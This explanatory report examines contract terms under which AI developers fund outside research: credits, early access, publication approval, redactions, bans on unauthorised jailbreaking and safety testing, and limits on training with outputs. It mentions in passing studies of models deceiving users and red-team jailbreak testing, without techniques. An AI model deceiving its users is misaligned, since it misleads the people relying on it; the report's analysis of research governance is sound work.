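# Contract terms in AI developers' funding of outside research

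## How AI developers support outside research and which documents bind the researcher

Companies that build frontier AI models ("developers") support a good deal of research by people they do not employ. They give university groups, nonprofit evaluators and independent security researchers money, free use of their models, access to models before release and, most recently, desks inside the company. Outsiders want this help because the most capable models run on the developers' own servers and thorough testing is expensive. Developers have their own reasons for offering it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that the large developers fund, points out that outside assessors try methods the company did not choose and add capacity when its own teams run short.

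All of this support comes with terms that govern who may publish what, who owns the results, which experiments a researcher may run and what happens to the researcher's account if the company objects. Anyone about to sign or rely on the research needs to know whether the terms would let the developer stop, delay or soften a finding it dislikes. That depends on the kind of support and on documents the researcher may have accepted with a click and never read.

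### The forms of support

The loosest form of support is the unrestricted gift, money that a developer gives to an institution without asking for deliverables or rights in the results. A university's gift office usually handles the paperwork, and the professor whose lab benefits may sign nothing. The developer gains goodwill and gets to know the lab, but it has nothing to enforce and can only decline to give again.

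A grant is money for a stated purpose. The university or nonprofit signs an often short letter and must report in some form on how it spent the money. The developer influences the work mostly at the start, by choosing among proposals, and again later if it pays in instalments. These arrangements are usual in research funding, but an individual developer's letter can differ. For example, funding called a gift is no longer unrestricted if the developer asks in the letter to see papers before publication.

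API credits are a prepaid allowance for using a developer's models through its programming interface, which lets other programs send requests to the models. Researchers often sign nothing and instead accept the standard terms online when they open an account. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* apply to both purchased and free credits. In return, the developer gets research on questions it cares about. OpenAI lists some of these in its *Sharing & publication policy*, including misuse and the inner workings of models, and lets applicants propose others. The researcher also agrees to follow the developer's usage policy, the rules on what people may do with its models, which the developer enforces through warnings and account suspension. Even well-established groups use such help. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta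 and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens, the units in which developers measure model use.

Early model access means use of a model before its public release. In *Early access for safety testing*, an invitation that closed in January 2025, OpenAI asked safety researchers to build new evaluations and to demonstrate, under controlled conditions, how its upcoming models could cause serious harm. Researchers or their employers normally sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing confidential information. The developer learns of problems before launch, but any result about an unreleased model also reveals something about an upcoming product, so publication tends to follow the company's timetable.

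Under a sponsored research agreement, a company pays an institution for a defined project and receives specific rights in return. A university signs through its contracts office because a professor generally cannot commit it to a contract. The company typically gets progress reports, a chance to read manuscripts before submission and an option to license inventions, but universities commonly insist on keeping the decision to publish.

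In commissioned work, the developer is a customer. The assessor signs a services contract and delivers an evaluation or a benchmark, such as the FrontierMath problem set that OpenAI paid for. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, API credits or both, and some decline it. OpenAI states that no payment depends on the results. It also published excerpts from the contracts, in which the assessor is the "Supplier" and needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing. A services contract can also incorporate other documents. For example, OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, form part of its agreements with professional services providers.

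An embedded assessor works inside the developer, with access to internal models or records. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, the nonprofit research lab takes no fee for its six weeks of work. OpenAI pays for computing, supplies devices and workspace, and approves each person who comes in. In return, it gets an outside critique of its internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

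Embedding outside researchers at a developer makes it hard to rank funding arrangements by how much control the developer has. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, subject to redactions and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models, while a supplier bound by the terms in OpenAI's published excerpts needs approval for the whole text. But OpenAI decides day by day which models and records Transluce staff may see, and no gift or grant gives a funder that kind of control over the work.

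### How a one-page letter becomes a stack of documents

An award letter may not contain all the terms that apply to a researcher. Suppose a developer sends a lab a one-page letter awarding credits for research on deceptive behaviour in models. The letter gives the amount, purpose and end date but does not mention publication, testing methods or confidentiality, so the lab's director reasonably concludes that there are no conditions. When a student opens the account, however, they click "I agree" to terms of use that may cover those subjects.

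Clicking to accept the terms also binds the researcher to other documents that the terms name, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) incorporates the company's Service Terms, its Sharing & Publication Policy, its Usage Policies and "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing". A customer accepted all of these by signing up. OpenAI has since replaced those terms with a Services Agreement, whose May 2025 edition drops the open-ended phrase and limits "OpenAI Policies" to the three named documents. Separate clauses add the credit terms and a data processing addendum. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates a further edition to 1 January 2026.

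OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists 38 documents, including a UK tax strategy. A lab working on free credits needs to read roughly seven of them, but the director thought the lab had agreed to only one.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also incorporate other documents: its Usage Policy, a policy on supported countries and service-specific terms. They require the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who the customer is and how it uses the models. A group studying misuse could therefore have to explain its experiments to the company whose model it is testing.

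Both companies' terms contain an "entire agreement" clause. OpenAI's supersedes all earlier or simultaneous agreements and understandings on the same subject, written or oral. It may therefore override a grant letter, or an email from a staff researcher promising, before the account existed, that a certain kind of testing would be fine. A lawyer for the lab could argue that a grant and a service contract are different subjects, but it would be safer not to depend on that argument. A university also cannot rely on its standard purchasing conditions, because the same clause voids any terms in a customer's purchase order.

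When documents that do belong to the contract contradict each other, an order of precedence decides which one wins. OpenAI's has four ranks.

| Rank | Document | What it can mean for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order form: an ordering document that both sides sign, or the web page used for the purchase | The best place for a negotiated exception |
| 2 | Service terms | Early-access features come "as-is", without warranties |
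| 3 | Services Agreement | Bans bypassing safety measures; restricts public statements about the relationship |
| 4 | Remaining policies, on usage and on sharing and publication | Permitted uses; requests to report security problems |

If a signed order form permits a lab to bypass safety measures for one study, that permission overrides the general ban in the Services Agreement. The same sentence in a grant letter has no clear rank, because grant letters are not on the list. OpenAI's latest *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, further weaken the letter's position. They prevail over the customer's "Agreement", which OpenAI defines to include any "other agreement you have with us governing your use of the Services". A grant letter that sets rules for using the models could well fit that description. This conclusion is based on the text of the terms, not on a reported dispute. A lab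 can guard against the risk by asking for one line in the grant letter saying that the letter prevails over the standard terms, including the service terms by name.

The developer can also change the documents on its own after the researcher has accepted them. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI may update the contract or its policies on reasonable notice, which includes posting the new text on its website. It gives at least 30 days' notice of a change that "in its sole judgment" materially affects the customer, unless the law requires the change sooner. A customer who keeps using the service accepts the change. Anthropic's updates generally take effect 30 days after posting and do not apply retroactively, and Anthropic promises to email customers about them. OpenAI's credit terms are harsher because OpenAI can revise them with effect from the moment of posting.

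Developers have a fair case for this power. They serve very many customers under one set of rules and cannot renegotiate each contract when a new model makes a new kind of abuse possible. In 2025, Anthropic revised its Usage Policy to deal with AI agents and announced the change a month ahead. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that the company called the policy a "living document". Such changes are awkward for a three-year doctoral project, because an experiment that complied with the policy when the ethics board approved it may breach the policy by the time the student runs it.

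A lab has some protection against changes to the terms after it signs. OpenAI's updates do not apply to order forms that both sides signed before it gave notice of the update, unless the law requires the change or the customer starts using a newer service. OpenAI also defines the applicable policies as those in force at the start of the agreement, the most recent order form or the most recent renewal, whichever is latest. That definition is hard to reconcile with the clause on updates, and a lab would do well to write the version date into its letter. Larger customers get more protection. In a 2026 version for US government buyers, OpenAI keeps the same order of precedence but agrees that material updates need both parties' signatures and that any suspension for breach is subject to the government's disputes procedure. Procurement law forced those concessions. A lab that relies on free credits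 has no such legal protection and little leverage, but the government text at least shows that OpenAI can operate with a clause that requires both parties to agree to material changes.

### Four ways a term can affect an unfavourable finding

An approval right is the legal power to refuse publication of all or part of a work. A right to pre-publication review is weaker, since it only entitles the funder to see the manuscript first, but people often call both "review". The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require an assessor to submit work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication". OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the quoted clause does not limit its approval to those grounds, so that limit rests on the company's account of its practice. OpenAI lists reports that three critical-minded groups, METR, Apollo Research and the security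 firm Irregular, published after its review.

Contract terms can also delay publication of a finding. Review periods do this openly. The definition of confidential information in the same excerpts can do it less visibly, because it covers outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. Without written permission, an assessor who finds a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model must wait for the release to publish it. By then, it is too late for the finding to help the public judge whether the model should be released.

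A redaction right lets the funder remove specified information from a text that is otherwise free to appear, so a finding can be published on time without its evidence. Transluce concedes that OpenAI's redactions could limit its ability to share the full evidence for its claims. As a partial remedy, it may tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader permission to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which the organisation calls "meta-transparency". Evidence can also be lost when a contract ends. OpenAI undertakes to delete a customer's prompts and outputs within 30 days of that date, with some exceptions. This protects privacy, but a lab that kept its only copy on OpenAI's systems could lose it.

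Finally, a term can make the researcher afraid of losing support even if it doesn't mention findings. Anthropic may end a customer's contract for convenience (without giving a reason) on 30 days' notice. OpenAI can cancel a credit balance when it suspends or terminates an account under the main agreement. In its sharing policy, OpenAI welcomes research publications but adds that where they concern security or misuse, it "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users". A cautious researcher could read that as a promise to fix bugs or as a threat to their account. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when a term discourages research or publication without forbidding it. The usual proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith under stated rules.

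An evaluator's fear of losing future work is hard to document because its effect is to leave things unwritten. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually candid about this. METR had secured an agreement that the four participating companies could not veto the public report. It still acknowledged that its need for good working relations with them shaped the project, including its decision to let any company withdraw silently, and that it set a relatively high bar for pushing back on redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. The report shows that an evaluator with strong publication rights still adjusted what it wrote for the sake of the relationship. It is not evidence that METR hid an important finding, since METR stands by its conclusions and describes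 the omitted claims as weak. OpenAI's assurance that payment never depends on results does not address this problem, because it covers only the current job and the fear is about losing future ones.

### How little of the record is public

Anyone can read the standard online terms, but most negotiated agreements are not public, partly because the contracts themselves restrict disclosure. In the excerpts that OpenAI released, the supplier's confidential information includes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement", so an assessor would need permission to publish its own contract. OpenAI chose these "illustrative" excerpts, and the publication clause begins with an ellipsis.

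Ordinary customers face a similar rule under OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement, which bars each party from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. Read literally, this covers thanking OpenAI for credits in a paper's acknowledgements, a disclosure many journals require. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* had no such ban and regulated only the use of names and logos.

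In a survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades companies on safety, one company said it preferred not to name its outside evaluators. The embedded assessors have disclosed more about their 2026 arrangements, but Transluce's list of terms is its own summary, so readers cannot check the contract wording that would decide a dispute.

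## Conditions on free API credits and subscriptions

Outsiders can examine credit programmes more easily than any other kind of support, because a company that takes applications from thousands of strangers has to post its terms. None of the published programme terms from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon or Microsoft requires recipients to submit manuscripts, and none forbids criticism. The companies' influence comes mostly from choosing recipients, usually without explanation, and from being able to revoke credits. Amazon's terms also contain a confidentiality clause that could prevent a paper from being published.

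### The main credit programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a small programme that covers safety research. Under its Researcher Access Program, OpenAI gives up to $1,000 in credits for any of its public models. The credits expire after 12 months, and OpenAI does not extend or renew them. It especially wants to support researchers with little money. The usage policy still applies to recipients who study misuse. A second page for the programme, *Researcher Access Program application*, adds economic effects to the list of topics and leaves out interpretability, the study of how models work internally. This probably matters little, since applicants can propose other topics.

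The wait for credits may matter more. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and then takes up to four weeks to issue credits, or four to six weeks according to the second page. Someone who just misses a round waits about four months, and by then OpenAI may have replaced the model they planned to test.

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* sets the normal award at $1,000, with more in "rare special cases", for research on safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. Anthropic decides on applications monthly, may reject them for any reason and does not explain its decisions, citing the volume of applications, which sometimes reaches thousands in a week. The page gives no expiry date, so the credits expire after one year, the default in Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), unless the company names another date when it issues them.

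Anthropic's AI for Science Program offers far more money. In July 2026, it was offering up to $20,000 over six months, mainly for biology, and in August Anthropic extended it to more fields and raised the limit to $50,000 per project. Anthropic still restricted biologists and chemists to its Opus-class models, because its stronger Fable models block professional biology queries that could have dangerous uses. Biologists therefore could not use the credits to measure how well Fable models perform in their field. In the programme's official rules, last updated on 18 February 2026, Anthropic promises an "objective evaluation" of applications but reserves "sole discretion" over who wins and makes its interpretation of the rules final.

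Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* describes the Gemini Academic Program, which offers academics credits and higher rate limits (the number of requests an account may send in a given time). Google lists safety evaluations among its preferred topics. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, issues credits for a list of its own services. In its research programme, AWS caps student awards at $5,000 but sets no cap for faculty.

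In the table, "not stated" means that the programme's own pages contain no such term. The company's general account terms still apply.

| Term | OpenAI: Researcher Access | Anthropic: External Researcher Access | Anthropic: AI for Science | Google: Gemini Academic | AWS: Cloud Credit for Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $1,000 | Normally $1,000 | Up to $50,000 per project | Not stated | Students up to $5,000; faculty uncapped |
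| Duration | 12 months | One year by default | Six months as of July 2026 | Not stated | One year |
| Topics | Safety, misuse, fairness, social effects | High-priority safety and alignment | Sciences, after a biosecurity check | Any science; safety evaluations welcome | Academic research |
| Models | All public models | Standard public models | Public models; Opus-class only for biology and chemistry | Gemini | Eligible AWS services |
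| Selection | Quarterly | Monthly, no reasons given | Monthly, sole discretion | Monthly, at Google's discretion | Rolling, 90 to 120 days |
| Renewal | None | New applications allowed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cancellation | With the account | Credits lapse if the customer closes the account | Anthropic may end the programme at any time | At Google's discretion | At any time |
| Publicity | Not stated | Not stated | Perpetual licence to use names, photographs and voices | Not stated | AWS may use names and likenesses |
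| Data collection | Not stated | Checks for policy violations | All prompts and outputs; surveys and interviews | Not stated | Progress details for agreed projects |
| Manuscript review | None | None | None | None | None, but a broad confidentiality clause |

### What the companies ask for in return

The companies don't ask for manuscripts, probably because reading them would cost more than many of the awards are worth. However, OpenAI's application form asks for the research question and the planned use of its products, and the experiment then runs on the company's servers. A developer can therefore anticipate a critical study, even though the programme terms give it no right to delay the paper.

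The confidentiality clause in the AWS credit terms threatens publication more directly. Anyone who accepts the credits agrees to keep "in strict confidence" any information they discover about the services by using them, including security information. Read literally, this covers a measurement of how often a model offered as an AWS service gives dangerous advice. The clause has no end date and no exception for academic work, although AWS has good reason to keep security flaws private until it can fix them.

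AWS probably does not intend to suppress ordinary papers, since it offers research credits for benchmark tests, among other things, and asks recipients to acknowledge the programme in publications. But that request is hard to reconcile with another clause, which forbids public disclosure about the credit without prior written consent. A lab should get written permission for both the acknowledgement and the results before it starts.

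These clauses can also apply to an award described as unrestricted. According to the University at Albany's *Amazon Science*, the Amazon Research Awards are unrestricted gifts, Amazon keeps no intellectual property and recipients are free to publish. The University of Central Florida's *Call for proposals* (2025) lists typical awards of $70,000 to $80,000 in cash, plus AWS credits up to a maximum that ranges from $40,000 to $250,000 depending on the programme area. However, AWS applies its credit terms to all promotional credit. The confidentiality clause does not cover the cash, but a lab that redeems the credits accepts it unless it has negotiated an exception.

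Anthropic asks for the most data. Under the February edition of the AI for Science rules, recipients give the company a permanent licence to analyse everything they send and receive using the credits and to train models on it. They also warrant that their employer has agreed to this. The clause is a risk for evaluators because a benchmark loses much of its value once a model has trained on the questions. A lab that uses the credits to run a private test set gives Anthropic permission to train on it. Anthropic has expanded the programme since February, so applicants should check whether the current rules still include the licence.

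Recipients must also take part in surveys and interviews, and Anthropic may analyse and publish their responses in anonymised, aggregated form. The rules do not say that these will cover unpublished results, but an interviewer could easily ask about them. A lab would benefit from agreeing beforehand on what its members may discuss.

The publicity licence cannot stop a critical paper, but it would let Anthropic keep using the critic's photograph in advertising. The clause looks like standard wording for prize promotions. The rules refer to "winning" applications and a "Prize", and OpenAI's terms for a $50 student credit, published with the dates still blank, included an even broader publicity clause.

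Anthropic limits its total liability under the rules to the value of the credits or $1,000, whichever is less. A lab with a $50,000 award could recover at most $1,000. Recipients also give up any claim arising from the cancellation of the programme and, where the law allows, the right to seek a court order against the company. If Anthropic closed the programme halfway through a project, the lab would have almost no remedy. A company can fairly refuse to insure research that it supports for free, but this cap applies to deliberate withdrawals as well as accidents.

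Google has separate terms for its cloud research credits, which it has set at up to $5,000 for faculty and $1,000 for doctoral students. In the *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs*, recipients declare that the credits "will not negatively impact" Google's ability to do business with their university. This most likely addresses procurement law, under which a gift from a supplier can create a conflict of interest, rather than asking for loyalty, since it appears among declarations about ethics rules and legal authority. The terms also tie the credits to the project in the application, so a researcher who finds an unrelated flaw in a Google model cannot simply switch the remaining credits to studying it.

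Microsoft and Meta publish less about their conditions. Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* announces the end of the company's model-access programme for academics and names a successor focused on AI agents. Under the old conditions, in Microsoft's *How to apply* (2023), the company had sole discretion over selection and the right to publicise proposals with the applicants' names. It also accepted no duty to keep proposals confidential, which would have been a problem for a group planning to expose a weakness in a Microsoft product. Meta's *Open Innovation AI Research Community* offers professors workshops and a newsletter and does not mention credits.

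### Free subscriptions for academics

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also began to give academics free subscriptions to their chat products. OpenAI opened its programme in July and set a target of 100,000 researchers through 2027 (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). Each successful applicant could invite four collaborators. In an August letter to staff, the University of Oklahoma (2026) reported that OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, for up to 65,000 seats. OpenAI planned to fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants.

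A lottery protects critics well, because a company that draws names cannot pass over someone for an unwelcome paper, provided it applies the eligibility rules evenly. OpenAI may not use one in every round. *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, its help page for the November round, says only that meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval. By then OpenAI had cut the offer to three seats on its Plus plan for up to 12 months, though earlier recipients kept their original terms.

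Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) covers an initial 10,000 scientists for 12 months, with standard seats free and premium seats at $15 a month. The head of a lab applies and can then add members. If Anthropic ends the offer, enrolled labs keep their price for the rest of the 12 months, as long as they remain eligible and active. The AI for Science rules give weaker protection to a lab with $50,000 in credits.

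Anthropic may withdraw the special price after 90 days without "Qualifying Usage", and requests that its systems decline to process do not count. A lab that used its seats only to test whether Claude refuses dangerous requests could therefore look inactive if Claude refused them all. This example is an interpretation of the clause, not a reported case. After the 12 months, the plan renews automatically at the current full price unless the lab cancels.

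Neither company requires subscribers to share their results with it. OpenAI does not train on participants' data by default, but it may study how they use ChatGPT, combine this with public data and publish the findings in aggregate. Both companies aim the offers at natural scientists, mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers. OpenAI's list of fields does not cover social scientists who study how AI affects people, and Anthropic could include them only by treating their work as a "related" field. The subscriptions are also a poor substitute for API credits in large automated tests. Anthropic's offer, for example, excludes the API.

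### What $1,000 buys

The more free credits would cost to replace, the more a researcher depends on them. Developers charge by the million tokens, at a lower rate for the text a model reads (input) than for the text it writes (output). Quartz (2026) reported in July that Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for its Muse Spark 1.1 model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said this was roughly 25% of what Anthropic and OpenAI charge for comparable models, which implies that those companies charge about $5 and $17. These are rough estimates based on a competitor's remark, so a lab should use the list prices of its chosen model instead.

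A test of 1,000 written questions might use 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per question, including the model's reasoning in the output. One run would use 1 million input tokens at $5 per million and 2 million output tokens at $17 per million, for a total of $39. An award of $1,000 would pay for 25 runs, enough to ask the model every question five times in each of five phrasings.

Testing an agent costs far more because the model rereads its growing record of the task at every step. If an attempt takes 40 steps, and the model reads an average of 25,000 tokens and writes 750 at each step, the attempt uses 1 million input tokens and 30,000 output tokens and costs $5.51. An evaluation with 100 tasks and five attempts at each would cost $2,755.

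| | 1,000 questions, one run | 100 agent tasks, five attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1 million | 500 million |
| Output tokens | 2 million | 15 million |
| Cost at Meta's July price | $9.75 | $688.75 |
| Cost at the estimated OpenAI and Anthropic price | $39 | $2,755 |
| Share of the evaluation that $1,000 covers at the estimated price | 25 complete runs | 36% |

With $1,000, the lab could attempt every agent task once and most of them twice, which is too few attempts to show how consistently the model behaves. Developers commonly offer discounts for repeated input, which would reduce the cost. A $50,000 award would pay for 18 runs of the full agent evaluation.

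### Whether discretionary credits discourage criticism

A researcher who hopes for another award has a reason not to annoy the company that gives it. Anthropic does not explain rejections, so a researcher it turns down after a harsh paper cannot tell whether the paper played a part. Competition from thousands of other applicants is the more likely explanation, but a cautious researcher may still tone down the next paper. Giving no reasons would also make it hard for Anthropic to show that it had treated a critic fairly.

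The standard reply to concerns about a chilling effect is that anyone in a supported country can open an account and buy credits, as Anthropic states several times on its help page. The free credits pay for the same public models, so a critic who lost an award would lose funding but could still use them. For a university group with other funding, $1,000 is a small sum. OpenAI's ban on renewals also weakens the case for a chilling effect, because researchers have no renewal to lose. Once they have spent the credits, OpenAI can only turn down a later application, and it does not state on its programme pages whether past recipients may apply again.

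The companies do invite some unflattering research. In a call for rare-disease projects, Anthropic (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits and suggested evaluations of its models' performance that include "an honest accounting of where they fail". The results were to appear on a partner organisation's public website. This is evidence of openness, though a company can more easily welcome a list of medical errors than a paper showing that one of its safety claims was false.

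Buying credits is less realistic for the people OpenAI most wants to support. A doctoral student without a grant may not have $1,000 to spare, let alone $2,755. Few labs could replace a large award from their own budgets. A group that tests each new model over several years would be the most exposed, because it has to keep going back to the same company. On the six-month terms Anthropic offered in July, a three-year project would need six awards in a row.

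Some benefits also cannot be bought. Recipients in Anthropic's $1,000 programme get no exemption from the usage policy, but a researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek one through an internal process. An outside critic who pays for access does not have that option. Researchers who pay also remain subject to the developer's control over accounts, since OpenAI can cancel purchased credits too.

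A well-funded group that made a finding with $1,000 in credits therefore has little reason to soften it for fear of losing credits, but a lab that depends on repeated large awards has much more. The terms establish only what the companies could do, not that any of them has punished a critic. A lab can make itself less vulnerable by finishing the main experiments before it circulates the results and by keeping enough money to repeat the decisive test. That would take $39 for the written test above and nearly $3,000 for the agent test.

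## Restrictions on testing models and using their outputs

Credits pay for a researcher's requests to a model, but other terms limit which requests the researcher may send. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid users to get around a model's safeguards without permission, which researchers must do to test whether the safeguards work. The developer can enforce these bans by closing the researcher's account, which can prevent an unfavourable finding from being made at all, whereas a publication clause applies only once there is something to publish. Both companies also restrict copying their models and using the outputs to train other models. Neither has a clause against publishing benchmark results.

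### Safety tests that need permission

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either phrase. An October 2025 copy of the policies already contains both bans. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans jailbreaking (using prompts to bypass a model's safety training) "without prior authorization from Anthropic".

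The companies have a good reason to ban attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent produces the same dangerous text whoever sends it, and a monitoring system cannot detect the sender's motives. But the bans also cover a university group that tries several hundred known jailbreaks on each new model and publishes the success rates, so the group would need permission from the company whose safeguards it wants to measure.

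A lab with OpenAI credits could argue that its tests are not "unsolicited", because OpenAI invites research on misuse. But this argument is risky because the Services Agreement separately bans bypassing safety measures and takes precedence over OpenAI's policies. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that they emailed OpenAI to ask about research exemptions and got no reply.

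OpenAI grants exceptions to "specific partners" case by case, after considering who the partner is, what it plans to do and which safeguards it has. Each exception covers only the approved use. OpenAI's only example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement. A lab that receives an exception should have it written into a signed order form.

Some studies break the usage rules without attacking a model. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. Anthropic's were the most extensive, followed by OpenAI's. Google's were hard to collect because the company spreads them across many products. The paper concludes that the terms often leave researchers unsure what a company meant, and it identifies particular difficulties for security research, psychology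 and computational social science.

Several rules in the current policies could block research. OpenAI bans classifying people by their personal traits, including "inferring sensitive attributes", and makes no exception for people who consent. Read literally, this blocks a privacy study of whether a model can guess volunteers' religion from their posts. Anthropic bans using fake personas to convince people that they are talking to a human. That rule is aimed at scams, but it would also cover an experiment on whether people find an undisclosed AI more persuasive than a human writer, even if an ethics board had approved it.

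### Copying models and training on their outputs

The table compares the main restrictions on copying and reuse. Its last column gives examples of legitimate studies each restriction could block, inferred from its wording rather than from reported disputes.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Study at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting technology | No "model extraction or stealing attacks" | No reverse engineering or duplicating the services | Measuring how much of a model outsiders can reconstruct through the API |
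| Training on outputs | No training material for models meant to replace OpenAI's | No training of an AI model without authorisation | Testing whether a small model inherits faults from a larger one |
| Competing models | No use of outputs to develop them | No use of the services to build them | Building an open chatbot for public research |
| Sharing data | No supplying outputs for prohibited training | No helping others to build competitors | Releasing transcripts that anyone can train on |
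| Benchmark results | Evaluation and benchmarking allowed | No specific restriction | None directly |

The ban on extraction protects trade secrets that cost a great deal to develop. OpenAI's latest policies also ban getting around safeguards to extract "protected reasoning", which probably means the reasoning that a model produces before its answer and that OpenAI does not show in full. Researchers who study deception would like to compare that reasoning with the explanation the model gives users. They can use the reasoning OpenAI displays, but they need OpenAI's permission to make the full comparison.

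Both companies defend the limits on training partly on safety grounds. Developers often train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, and the copy can gain abilities without the original's safeguards. Anthropic adds in *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* that it cannot monitor how people use such copies. It also objects on commercial grounds, because it does not want customers to use its investment to build direct competitors. The safety argument is strong for a capable public chatbot but much weaker for a small model that a lab trains for one experiment and then deletes.

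Anthropic's rules on training are hard to reconcile. Its commercial terms forbid only the training of competing models, but its usage policy requires authorisation to train "an AI model" of any kind. Its help page allows customers to build tools such as sentiment classifiers, but also lists "using Outputs as training targets for models" as a prohibited use. A classifier trained to reproduce Claude's labels fits both descriptions. A lab that trains one would probably be safe, since Anthropic names classifiers as a permitted use, but it should still ask for written confirmation.

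OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement explicitly exempts models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer does not distribute them. A lab could train a detector of deceptive answers on OpenAI outputs, but it would lose the exemption if it posted the detector online for others to check. The lab could then argue that the detector does not compete with OpenAI. That argument would be easier to make for a narrow research tool than for a general safety filter, because OpenAI offers moderation tools.

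A developer can also enforce such limits through the model itself. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic had planned to secretly limit how much Claude Fable 5 would help competitors develop AI models. After researchers objected, the company said it would make the limits visible. A hidden limit can damage research more than an open ban, because an evaluator unaware of it would report a deliberate restriction as a lack of ability.

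### Sharing transcripts and benchmark results

A customer can normally publish its own prompts and a model's replies. Anthropic, for example, treats both as the customer's confidential information, not Anthropic's. It is less clear whether OpenAI's November policies allow a customer to publish them in bulk, because the policies' training restrictions apply even to people who do not train the resulting model, and they cover outputs from an evaluation that are "later used or supplied" for prohibited training.

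Suppose a lab posts 50,000 transcripts so that others can check its grading, and a stranger uses them to train a chatbot. OpenAI probably wrote the rule for companies that sell training data, and a lab that publishes for replication is not supplying training data in the ordinary sense, but the wording leaves room for an objection. A cautious lab might release only a sample, which would make an unfavourable result harder to verify, or attach a licence that forbids the training OpenAI prohibits. The risk is much clearer if the lab has an OpenAI model write the grading criteria for a safety benchmark and then offers those criteria to developers of rival models for training.

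Neither OpenAI's May 2025 agreement nor the use restrictions in Anthropic's commercial terms include a ban on publishing benchmark results, which would be an even more direct restriction. OpenAI now expressly permits "model evaluation and benchmarking" within the limits of its training rules. That permission does not clearly override the ban on circumventing safeguards, so a lab that benchmarks resistance to jailbreaks could comply with one rule and breach another. Researchers who use AWS credits to access a model must also account for the confidentiality clause in Amazon's terms.

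### OpenAI's Early Access Terms

OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* is a short document that contains several of these restrictions. OpenAI issued it on 20 December 2024, when it invited safety researchers to test upcoming models, including o3-mini, through its API. The terms applied in addition to OpenAI's ordinary Business Terms.

Participants could use the models only for safety research and could not share their access. OpenAI did not define safety research. A test of whether a model could help build a weapon would surely qualify, but a study of its effect on office jobs might not. If a researcher noticed a troubling result outside the approved purpose, investigating it could breach the terms.

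OpenAI could review prompts and completions (the model's replies) to enforce the terms, much as its Business Terms already let it use customer content to enforce its policies. For an unreleased model, though, such a review could show the company which weakness a researcher was investigating before the researcher had written about it. Participants did not have to give OpenAI feedback, but the company could make unrestricted use of any they gave.

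The early access terms gave OpenAI broader power than usual to withdraw access. It could remove any feature without notice, whereas under the older Business Terms it had promised reasonable efforts to warn customers and let them fix a problem before a suspension. The practical reason was that an unfinished model may change or turn out to be unsafe. But a researcher who lost access halfway through a comparison might be unable to finish it, because the version under test might never become public.

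The early access terms also banned using outputs to train any model, whereas the Business Terms banned training only competing models and made an exception for undistributed classifiers. A participant could therefore record examples of o3-mini deceiving its user but could not train a detector on them. The early access terms did not themselves require participants to submit manuscripts or prohibit publication, but the confidentiality clause in the Business Terms still applied.

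OpenAI still had the document on its website, unchanged, in June 2026. It now applies to little, because applications have closed, o3-mini has long been public and OpenAI has replaced the underlying Business Terms. The training ban has no end date, so it probably still covers outputs that former participants kept. Anyone invited to test a new model would probably receive a different contract. OpenAI still does not promise, in its November 2026 service terms, that early access features will run without interruption.

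### Why credits do not protect red-teamers

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic tells applicants for its research credits that its usual enforcement applies to them whenever an organisation's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds". A red team is likely to reach such a threshold quickly, because most of its prompts are meant to be violations. Anthropic says it cannot keep a free programme of this size sustainable if it offers exemptions. A general exemption would also attract people who wanted harmful outputs and could write a convincing research proposal.

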